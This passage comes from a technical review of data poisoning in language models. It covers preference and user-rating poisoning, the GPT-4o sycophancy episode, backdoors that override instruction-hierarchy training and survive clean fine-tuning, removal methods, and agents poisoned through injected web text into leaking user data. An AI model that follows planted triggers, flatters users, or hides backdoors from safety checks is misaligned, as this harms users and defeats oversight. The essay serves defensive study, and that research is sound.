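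The penalty for leaving the starting point sets a second hurdle. If the model complied with probability $q_0$ before reinforcement learning and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

With $q_0$ at 1%, compliance becomes the more likely choice only if $\Delta$ exceeds about $4.6\beta$. A reward model that scores the harmful answer only slightly higher counts as fooled in the accuracy table, but the gap may be too small to change the language model. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison widened the score gap in favor of the harmful answers. It also put more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning phase, which gave the model more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. They suggest that the procedure also resists poisoning because human annotators often disagree, so it already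 has to tolerate wrong labels.

The 5% threshold depends on the length of training and the scope of the attack. With two passes of PPO instead of one, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to one subject, murder, also worked at 3% but spread poorly to other harmful subjects.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't explain the whole difference between these 2,100 comparisons and the few dozen examples that Souly and colleagues needed in supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr trained models by supervised fine-tuning alone on their own poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and got no backdoor that worked on new prompts. The data may explain this, since the worse of two answers in the Anthropic set is often only mildly harmful, whereas Souly and colleagues paired harmful questions with openly harmful answers.

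### Splitting the annotator's powers

The tenfold difference between the reward model and the language model is still good evidence that splitting write access helps. The attacker and the data are the same in both measurements, but the language model's final training step reinforces answers that the model itself generates rather than answers the attacker wrote.

The result depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, an assumption that Rando and Tramèr call crucial. If the developer used prompts from a different source, the trigger would not appear in that phase, and the language model would never earn a reward for responding to it. This should increase the protection, although the team did not test it.

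A developer could also have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr mention in a footnote. No single annotator could then both add a trigger and reverse the label. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence that this would be worth the extra labor. On the same Anthropic data, an attacker who could alter both prompts and labels needed at most 4–5% of the comparisons. An attacker who could only reverse labels needed about 25%, even after choosing the most influential ones. Two annotators who colluded would undo the separation.

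Some newer training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can work without outside labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that when a fixed rule does the scoring, the attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. But this protection disappears if outsiders can write the answers, as untrusted computers did in an attack the paper cites on a decentralized version of GRPO. In either case, an attacker can still write prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor against safety training in reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards, which uses no reward model.

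### Direct preference methods lose part of the protection

DPO trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model does not need to write a harmful answer before training can reinforce it, since the dataset already contains one. This removes the hurdle that did most to protect the language model in the simplified calculation, so one would expect DPO to give way at a much lower poisoning rate.

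Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and found that randomly chosen poisoned comparisons took effect at around 4–5% of the data, about the same as in the PPO experiments. The attack needed less poisoned data when the attacker used a model already trained on the clean data to choose which comparisons to poison. GPT-4 rated the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers for harmfulness, from 1 to 5. After five training passes, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned this way and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random.

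The paper's abstract contrasts this 0.5% for DPO with 4% for PPO, but the DPO attacker selected which comparisons to poison, while the PPO attacker chose them at random. The fairer comparison is with a test in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons with the widest gap in harmfulness. Selecting them this way helped little against the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-level structure protects it from selective attacks, but they did not run PPO themselves, and the two selection methods differ. A selective attacker also needs the dataset and a close copy of the model. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models. These requirements are a serious obstacle when a company keeps its model private, but a smaller one when the developer starts from an open model and a public dataset.

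DPO has its own weakness as a way to plant behavior. Its loss depends on the difference between two answers, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one likely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation for a modest result. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, a Pythia model showed the attacker's behavior on 30% of new test prompts and a Qwen model on 7%, even though both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the similar, more general point that preference labels affect the final model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

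Theory even offers a case in which DPO is the safer choice. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many comparisons an attacker must add to $\bar n$ clean ones to turn a model with parameters $\theta_0$ into one close to a target $\theta^\dagger$. For DPO the number is at least

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\lVert \theta^\dagger - \theta_0 \rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2 \right\rceil - \bar n,$$

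where $\lambda$ measures how strongly training holds the parameters in place, $\xi \approx 0.28$ is a constant and $\epsilon'$ is the attacker's tolerance for error. Once the target is well outside that tolerance, the first term grows roughly with the square of the distance. DPO therefore becomes less susceptible relative to reward-model training as the attacker's goal moves further from the starting model.

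However, the theorem does not settle the practical question, because it covers simplified models and an attacker who knows everything about the training. With a large clean dataset, the lower bound can fall below zero, where it rules nothing out. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning always finds the best policy for the learned reward. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the attack failed because reinforcement learning did not fully transfer the reward model's preference to the language model's behavior.

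Later attacks on DPO are harder to detect but require a similar share of poisoned data. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues report in *AdvBDGen* (AAAI 2026) that poisoning 3% of the preference data was enough for an effective backdoor. Their attacker could change prompts and reverse labels but had no access to the target model's weights. Additional safety training, before or after the poisoning, did not remove the backdoor. Latent adversarial training markedly reduced it. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, so the developer does not need to know the trigger. It can somewhat reduce general performance.

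### Honesty in the preference data

Most of these attacks aim at harmful answers. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) also tested attacks on honesty and truthfulness. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For one quality at a time, they poisoned 5% of the data (3,098 comparisons) by marking the answer worse in that quality as the preferred one when the prompt contained a trigger. They then trained 21 open models with DPO and scored their answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the difference between the clean and poisoned models' scores on triggered prompts. The averages come from the paper's figures for individual models.

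| Quality attacked | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Average over 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 points | 57.7 points | 42.2 points |
| Instruction-following | 15.3 points | 46.9 points | 36.4 points |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 points | 19.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Honesty | 0.2 points | 11.6 points | 5.0 points |

Honesty and truthfulness held up much better than the other two. The two answers in a poisoned pair differed by an average of 2.3 points in honesty on the dataset's own scale and only 1.9 in helpfulness, so weak poison does not explain the result. A likelier reason is that a model can copy the visible features of unhelpfulness, such as ignoring half the question, in any context. To be dishonest about a new question, the model must apply a more abstract lesson and give an answer containing something false that it could have avoided. The scoring may matter too, since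 an automatic scorer probably detects an unhelpful answer more reliably than a confident falsehood.

The average loss of honesty was small, but in the Qwen-2.5 family the loss rose with every step in model size: 0.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.2 at 1.5 billion, 4.2 at 3 billion, 8.4 at 7 billion and 11.6 at 14 billion. Small models may have less honesty to lose. If so, the averages understate what the same share of poison would do to a stronger model, though one family up to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence for models many times larger. Without the trigger, scores generally stayed within about two points of the clean model's.

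The choice of training method made some difference. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four other direct methods on the Anthropic data, all using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. IPO, a variant designed to overfit less, resisted the poison best. Its harmlessness score on triggered prompts fell by 15.9 points, compared with 22.7 for DPO. The score fell by 19.4 points for rDPO, a variant built to cope with wrong labels. This limited benefit makes sense because rDPO is designed for random errors, while an attacker's errors all point the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes existing robust methods for fixed preference datasets as aimed at random noise or shifts in the data.

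The problem remains when a model replaces human annotators. Fu and colleagues point out that developers who buy judgments from people or from proprietary models usually lack a full record of how those judgments were made. Olmo 3's developers have to trust the two Qwen models and whoever trained them, instead of annotators.

### User ratings as a writable reward

When a company trains a model on its users' ratings, far more people can influence the reward than when it relies on an annotation team. OpenAI saw the effects in April 2025, though no attacker was involved. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

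OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

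An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect without anyone changing the old one. Suppose the total reward is $(1-w)$ times the developer's safety signal plus $w$ times the user signal, and a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the safety signal but two points higher on the user signal. Flattery then earns the greater total reward when $w$ exceeds one third, even though the safety signal still penalizes it by one point.

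OpenAI's review did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI relied on the trial. Such trials measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward, and those ratings cannot serve as an independent check on a model trained to maximize them. Public rankings built from users' votes are not a reliable alternative, since *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that people can manipulate those too.

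ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their sincere, uncoordinated preferences were enough to help weaken a safety disposition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Even a small minority of users can change how a model treats people like them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on simulated users, 2% of whom rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to recognize these users from the conversation and treated the others normally. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, although nobody planted it.

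In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate manipulation by an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. The same restriction slowed the dishonest annotator, but it offers incomplete protection because whoever writes the prompt also influences the answers and can then reward those that suit the attack. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned, mostly with a method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs.

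In one version of the experiments, the attacker could insert answers directly. The model then chose a false claim about an invented subject in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open questions. When the attacker controlled only prompts and ratings, the model chose the false claim in 51% to 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. On open questions about invented subjects or false financial news, it went back to its earlier answers in every set of up to 5,000 examples. False answers appeared only when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then in 16% of cases. Restricting the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore did little to protect the model's choice between two given statements, but it largely protected its answers to open questions.

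Insecure programming was the exception. After training on the standard mix of 2,000 examples, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overwriting what it knows. If so, sycophancy should be an easy target for manipulated ratings and refusal might be a harder one, but the team tested neither.

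The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. In two-option questions about false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones gave a success rate of 73%, compared with 34% without poison. With DPO, the attack on invented subjects was much less effective on two-option questions, at about 11%. But false claims appeared in 5% of open answers, whereas the main method had left the model's open answers unchanged with the same amount of data. These results come from small open models with no filter on the ratings. A commercial service may discard suspicious accounts or limit how much one user's ratings count.

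## Teaching the instruction hierarchy to a model that is already poisoned

In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in text that a model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it instead of the user's or developer's instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a résumé telling a screening model to award the top score. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, often in a separate step after general fine-tuning. If an attacker has already poisoned the fine-tuning data, that step starts from a compromised model.

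### How StruQ and SecAlign teach the rule

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old weakness in telephone networks. Phone exchanges received control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle with the right pitch. The weakness disappeared when the phone system separated the two channels, and StruQ tries to do the same for language models. A program in front of the model puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data.

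The model still has to learn what the fields mean. The team started from a public set of instruction examples and left half of them unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example had a data field, they added an instruction taken from a different example. The target answer always responds to the original instruction alone. For an input $x$ with an injected instruction and the correct answer $y_w$, training minimizes

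$$-\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on unusual prompts. On two 7-billion-parameter models, it cut the success rate of handwritten injections from as much as 96% to 2% or less and hardly changed the quality of normal answers. It worked less well against automated attacks that search for effective wording, the strongest of which still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

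In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness to the training objective. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so making the correct one more likely has little effect on the probability of any particular wrong one. SecAlign therefore also shows the model an answer to avoid, $y_l$, which responds to the injected instruction. In one training example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes the task, checking whether a number is prime, followed by "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer, $y_w$, is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training minimizes the DPO loss, $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ measures how far this step has moved the model from $y_l$ toward $y_w$. A short program can build the pairs from existing examples, so nobody has to judge the answers. On two models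 that had already gone through commercial fine-tuning, the strongest attack succeeded 1% and 8% of the time after SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% after StruQ.

Both methods separate instructions from data when the model is in use. Neither separates trusted from untrusted examples in the training data.

### A backdoor that outranks the hierarchy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested what happens when an attacker reaches the fine-tuning data first. The attacker might publish a dataset or work as a data labeler, and controls neither the training process nor the hierarchy training that follows. The aim is a model $M$ that behaves as follows:

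$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{answer to the injected instruction} & \text{if the trigger marks it,} \\ \text{answer to the original instruction} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line is what the developer wants. Each poisoned example contains only harmless instructions and shows the model answering an ordinary request, but together the examples teach the model which instruction takes precedence. Clarke and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that looking at training examples one at a time can underestimate what a dataset teaches, and that lesson applies here.

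The experiment had three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples from two public datasets, with about 2,000 of them poisoned.
2. It trained the resulting models on about 20,000 clean hierarchy examples, using either StruQ or SecAlign.
3. It attacked the models with five ordinary kinds of prompt injection and, separately, with injections that carried the trigger.

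In this arrangement, outside data and safety data enter training in successive steps, with the safety data last. The team used four test tasks, in which the injected instruction told the model to output a phishing address (500 cases), write an advertisement for a named company (500), answer an unrelated question (160), or reveal a password that the system prompt had told it to protect (208). The table gives attack success rates.

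| Task | Attack and defense | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Best ordinary injection, SecAlign | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| | Backdoor, StruQ | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| | Backdoor, SecAlign | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Advertisement | Best ordinary injection, SecAlign | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| | Backdoor, StruQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Backdoor, SecAlign | 100% | 50% | 100% |
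| Unrelated question | Best ordinary injection, SecAlign | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| | Backdoor, StruQ | 92.5% | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| | Backdoor, SecAlign | 99.4% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Password | Best ordinary injection, SecAlign | 9.6% | 55.8% | 11.5% |
| | Backdoor, StruQ | 73.6% | 88.9% | 81.7% |
| | Backdoor, SecAlign | 60.6% | 63.5% | 59.1% |

On the phishing task, injections without the trigger succeeded against the SecAlign models at most 0.4% of the time. A developer who tested only those would have concluded that the training had worked, but injections with the trigger succeeded about 98% of the time. General knowledge tests would not have raised suspicion either, since the backdoor lowered the models' scores by no more than 0.5%.

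The backdoor also made models ignore the user's question more often than ordinary injections did. In tests without any defense, models under ordinary attack often answered both the user's question and the injected one. When the trigger was present, they answered the user's question in fewer than 1% of responses.

However, SecAlign halved the backdoor's success on Mistral in the advertisement task. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that some of the hierarchy examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something particular to Mistral may also have contributed. If the first explanation is right, clean training can weaken a backdoor when it includes similar instructions, but a result from one model on one task is weak evidence for this.

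The password task is the other exception. The trigger had to override an explicit prohibition in the system prompt, and with SecAlign it succeeded about 60% of the time. On Mistral, ordinary injections already succeeded 55.8% of the time, so the backdoor added less than eight percentage points.

A backdoor in the hierarchy does not necessarily disable other safety dispositions. In individual test cases before hierarchy training, the team marked a request for harmful content with the trigger. The poisoned Qwen2 model complied, but the Llama3 model refused.

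### What the dose changes

The team also varied the amount of poison, but only for Qwen2-7B on the phishing task. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, or about 500 examples, worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1%, or about 100 examples, the attack succeeded roughly 70% of the time without a defense and about 7% after StruQ.

Hierarchy training therefore makes the model less likely to follow triggered instructions, but not by enough to overcome a well-learned backdoor. The same size of effect could produce both results. A drop in the success rate from 70% to 7% lowers the log-odds of following the triggered instruction by about 3.4. If a backdoor works 99.9% of the time, the same reduction in log-odds still leaves it working 97% of the time. The actual effect may not be so uniform, but the calculation shows how backdoors with success rates close to 100% can differ greatly in how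 firmly the model has learned them.

The result suggests that developers could protect a model by combining limits on poisoned data with hierarchy training, even where neither is enough alone. Fine-tuning on 100 poisoned examples left the model badly compromised, and StruQ then repaired most of the damage, but it failed to do so when there were 500 or more. The threshold for this model and task probably lies between 100 and 500 examples.

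Every run used 100,000 fine-tuning examples, so that threshold could be a count or a percentage. If the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found also holds here, a larger clean dataset would offer little protection. Their attack needed fewer poisoned examples than this one, but it trained a different behavior into a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable. The dose test also leaves out SecAlign, which might tolerate more poison than StruQ.

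### Why clean training leaves the exception in place

Suppose that after hierarchy training, one model ignores every instruction in the data field and another ignores all except those marked by the trigger. If no hierarchy example contains the trigger, both models give the same answers on the whole training set and have the same loss. The poisoned model starts out much closer to the second, and training does not directly push it toward the first.

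The training signal also weakens as the model improves. In SecAlign, each example's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start, when $m$ is 0, to below 0.01 once $m$ reaches 5. If a model already resists injections that lack the trigger, it therefore receives almost no further correction, even if it still obeys every injection with the trigger.

Extra refusals in a mixed dataset fail to dilute a backdoor for much the same reason. Here, though, the poisoned examples stop before the clean training begins, so nothing reinforces the exception either. The exception can fade if training happens to change parameters it depends on. How much it fades depends on the model, the behavior and the training data.

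Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the trigger directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six open models by continuing pretraining on web text, though two in one model family dated from its original pretraining. The planted behaviors included switching to French, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. The team then trained the models for 20 more steps on clean web text, with 1,024 passages per step.

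In the control run, none of the more than 20,000 passages contained a trigger, and the backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept working as before. In the other runs, 1% of the passages, or about 205, contained the trigger for one backdoor, followed by the passage's normal continuation. This was enough to suppress that backdoor.

Even training examples that contain the right trigger may not be enough if they cover the wrong kind of request. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, then tried to remove them by fine-tuning on 100 clean examples for five passes.

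| Further training | Average attack success, Gemma | Average attack success, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 100 clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| The same examples with the trigger added | 29.4% | 29.6% |

When the examples included the trigger, the success rate of four of the six backdoors dropped to 1% or less in both models. The other two still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. They made the model insert a secret key into its code, but only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. They probably survived because the 100 examples were mostly general requests, so the model rarely, if ever, saw the trigger together with a request for code.

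### Earlier evidence that backdoors persist

Concern about backdoors that outlast safety training predates the work on instruction hierarchies. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that some deceptive or triggered behaviors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training rewards a model for behaving well on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. Hubinger and colleagues found that it may teach the model to recognize its trigger more accurately instead of removing the behavior.

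StruQ and SecAlign are forms of adversarial training, since they train models on simulated attacks. In principle, they could sharpen a backdoor in the same way by giving the model thousands of examples of injected instructions that it should not obey. Chen, Li and colleagues measured how often the trigger worked, but not how precisely the models distinguished it from similar text, so their experiments don't show whether this happened.

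Backdoors do not always persist. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried mixing the parameters of a clean pretrained version of each model into the poisoned one, then fine-tuning the result on clean data. They had clean versions because their attacker had touched only the fine-tuning data. This repair cut the phishing attack's success rate on Llama3 to 0%, but the advertisement attack still succeeded 50.2% of the time on Llama3, 90.6% on Mistral and 92.4% on Qwen2. Perplexity filters, which look for improbable text, did not reliably catch the poisoned examples.

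### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

A developer who has found the trigger can train directly against it. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on prompts containing the trigger can remove the behavior it sets off. Kim and colleagues used this method for the last row of the table above and compared it with their own, NEEDLE, which edits the model's parameters without further training.

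NEEDLE starts by comparing the model's internal activity with and without the trigger. The average difference, after a small correction, gives a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. One could simply stop the model from writing anything in that direction, but Kim and colleagues found that it overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. They therefore collect four refusal directions as the columns of a matrix $R$ and take the part of $b$ that lies outside them, $u = (I - RR^\top)b$. Each affected weight matrix $W$ then becomes

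$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The new matrix has no output along the backdoor direction, since $b^\top W' = 0$, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. A further adjustment corrects for the effects of edits in earlier layers.

This reduced average attack success to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and to zero for the code backdoors that had survived fine-tuning. On one Gemma backdoor, removing $b$ without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method.

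Fine-tuning on the trigger can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Some of the backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, and training it to answer those requests removed these backdoors almost completely. By the paper's figures, the same training raised the rate of harmful responses by about 12 to 19 points. A developer who repairs one safety behavior therefore has to test the others again.

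### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Usually the developer doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. *Simulate and Eliminate* proposes learning a substitute prompt that imitates the unknown trigger's effect, then training against it. Another approach relies on Bouger and colleagues' observation that removing one backdoor sometimes removes others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the trigger for German or the triggers that changed upper and lower case also suppressed the trigger for French. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

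Bouger and colleagues found that this transfer depended on how similarly two removals changed the model's internal activity. But each of their triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. A trigger of another form might be harder to remove.

Huang and colleagues tested the approach with more varied triggers in AI agents that use tools. They installed a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money, under a certain condition. Acting as a defender unaware of this backdoor, they then added a second one with a different trigger and action. Finally, they trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the first backdoor.

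In 100 experiments where the second backdoor took hold, its installation alone had the following effects on the first:

| Outcome for the first backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognized, original action gone | 19 |
| Partly active | 10 |
| Still active | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger caused the defender's chosen action at least half the time. The first backdoor never stayed fully active when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages or two locations. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately match its type.

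The final training step removed most of what was left of the original attack. The attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender trained it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. One repaired model behaved normally but still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, so some ability to recognize the trigger can remain after the harmful action disappears.

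An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, installing the defender's own backdoor erased only 36% of them. Training against the defender's trigger then removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. When Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, training against that trigger removed the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases.

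These results are considerably better than those of StruQ and SecAlign against the hierarchy backdoor, but the experiments involve different attacks. Huang and colleagues used one model and one testing environment, and they did not target a backdoor that changes which instructions take precedence. Any further fine-tuning might also have produced some of the erasure.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on details a defender is unlikely to know. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived particularly well and rebuilt them with training examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but further training erased four of the five. The team had to measure these outcomes by testing the repaired agents with the original triggers, which a real defender would not have.

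## Agent training data collected from places an attacker can edit

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as clicking links and running programs, and reads the results. Training one requires records of tasks done well, which are slow and expensive for people to produce. Many developers therefore have a strong teacher model carry out the tasks, then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper student model on the recordings. Because the teacher browses websites and uses outside tools, the recordings contain text written by strangers.

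### How a stranger's text becomes a lesson

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe a recorded run as a sequence of observations and actions,

$$\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)\}.$$

An observation $o_t$ can include the user's request, a web page or the output of a tool, and $a_t$ is the teacher's next action. Supervised fine-tuning uses each observation as the prompt and each action as the answer to imitate.

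The student learns to reproduce the teacher's action $a_t$ but not the observation $o_t$, part of which comes from a web page. The teacher reads the page before acting, so if it follows an instruction there, whoever wrote the page has determined $a_t$ as well.

This is an exception to the claim in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that arbitrary web users cannot reach the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that some post-training data is public, so some attacks on that data need no internal access.

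### Three points of entry

Boisvert and colleagues tested attackers in three positions. Each attacker aimed to produce an agent that sends a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger is present and otherwise works normally.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the recorded runs | Fine-tunes a clean model on them |
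| Model supplier | The starting model | Fine-tunes it on clean runs |
| Author of a web page or tool | Text the teacher reads | Records the teacher, then fine-tunes a student |

The team used two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, and most of the experiments used its 115 retail test tasks. WebArena tests agents on websites, and the experiments with it used 165 tasks. The students were open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

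A data supplier needed few poisoned records. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Poisoned records | Share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On WebArena, 225 poisoned records were the fewest that had any effect. On τ-Bench, the effect jumped so steeply between 80 and 100 records that the exact threshold might well shift in another training run. With 200 poisoned records, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and about 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

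The backdoor also spread to a kind of task the poisoned records did not cover. After training on retail records, 5% of them poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks with the trigger, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

To test an attack by the model supplier, the team started from models it had trained on heavily poisoned data, 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Further fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples left the attack success rate above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, even though the clean WebArena data came from the same source as the original training set. Backdoors learned from so much poisoned data are probably harder to remove than those that 100 poisoned records would produce, so this test doesn't show how well clean training would repair a lighter attack.

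### Poisoning the place where the teacher works

The attacker only writes text in a web page or tool output, and does not edit the dataset directly. In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled one tool, and its output contained instructions to leak the user's details. In the WebArena version, the instructions were in web pages. These prompt injections target the teacher during data collection, and the student is then trained on the teacher's mistakes.

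Copies of Llama 3.1 70B made the WebArena recordings by exploring the websites. Every few steps, another copy wrote a goal that fitted the actions so far, and another judged whether the run made sense for that goal. The developer kept only high-scoring runs, but poisoned runs still passed this check and made up 1,242 of about 54,000 records.

| Benchmark | Poisoned share | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
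|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 5% | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 2.3% | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

The trigger in this test was the injected text itself, so the experiment shows that a student can become far more likely to follow an injection that its teacher followed. It does not show that the student acquires a hidden response to an unrelated signal or becomes more vulnerable to other injections. The experiment also did not include a student fine-tuned on clean runs for comparison. The original WebArena student could hardly complete any task, and clean training alone might have changed how often it followed instructions in web pages.

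How many poisoned records an attacker gets depends on the teacher as well as on the attacker. Suppose the developer collects $N$ records, a share $e$ of them contain the attacker's text, the teacher follows it with probability $s$, and a poisoned record passes the quality check with probability $k$. The expected number of poisoned records is then

$$n_p = N e s k.$$

An attacker who wants 225 poisoned records in a set of 54,000 must get their text into about 2.1% of the records if the teacher follows the injection 20% of the time, and into about 42% if the teacher follows it only 1% of the time. Both figures assume that the quality check removes none of the poisoned records. Training the teacher to resist prompt injection therefore also protects the student's data. Because Boisvert and colleagues placed the injections themselves and used old models as teachers, their poisoned shares do not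 indicate what an outside attacker could achieve against a developer in 2026.

### What task scores and filters missed

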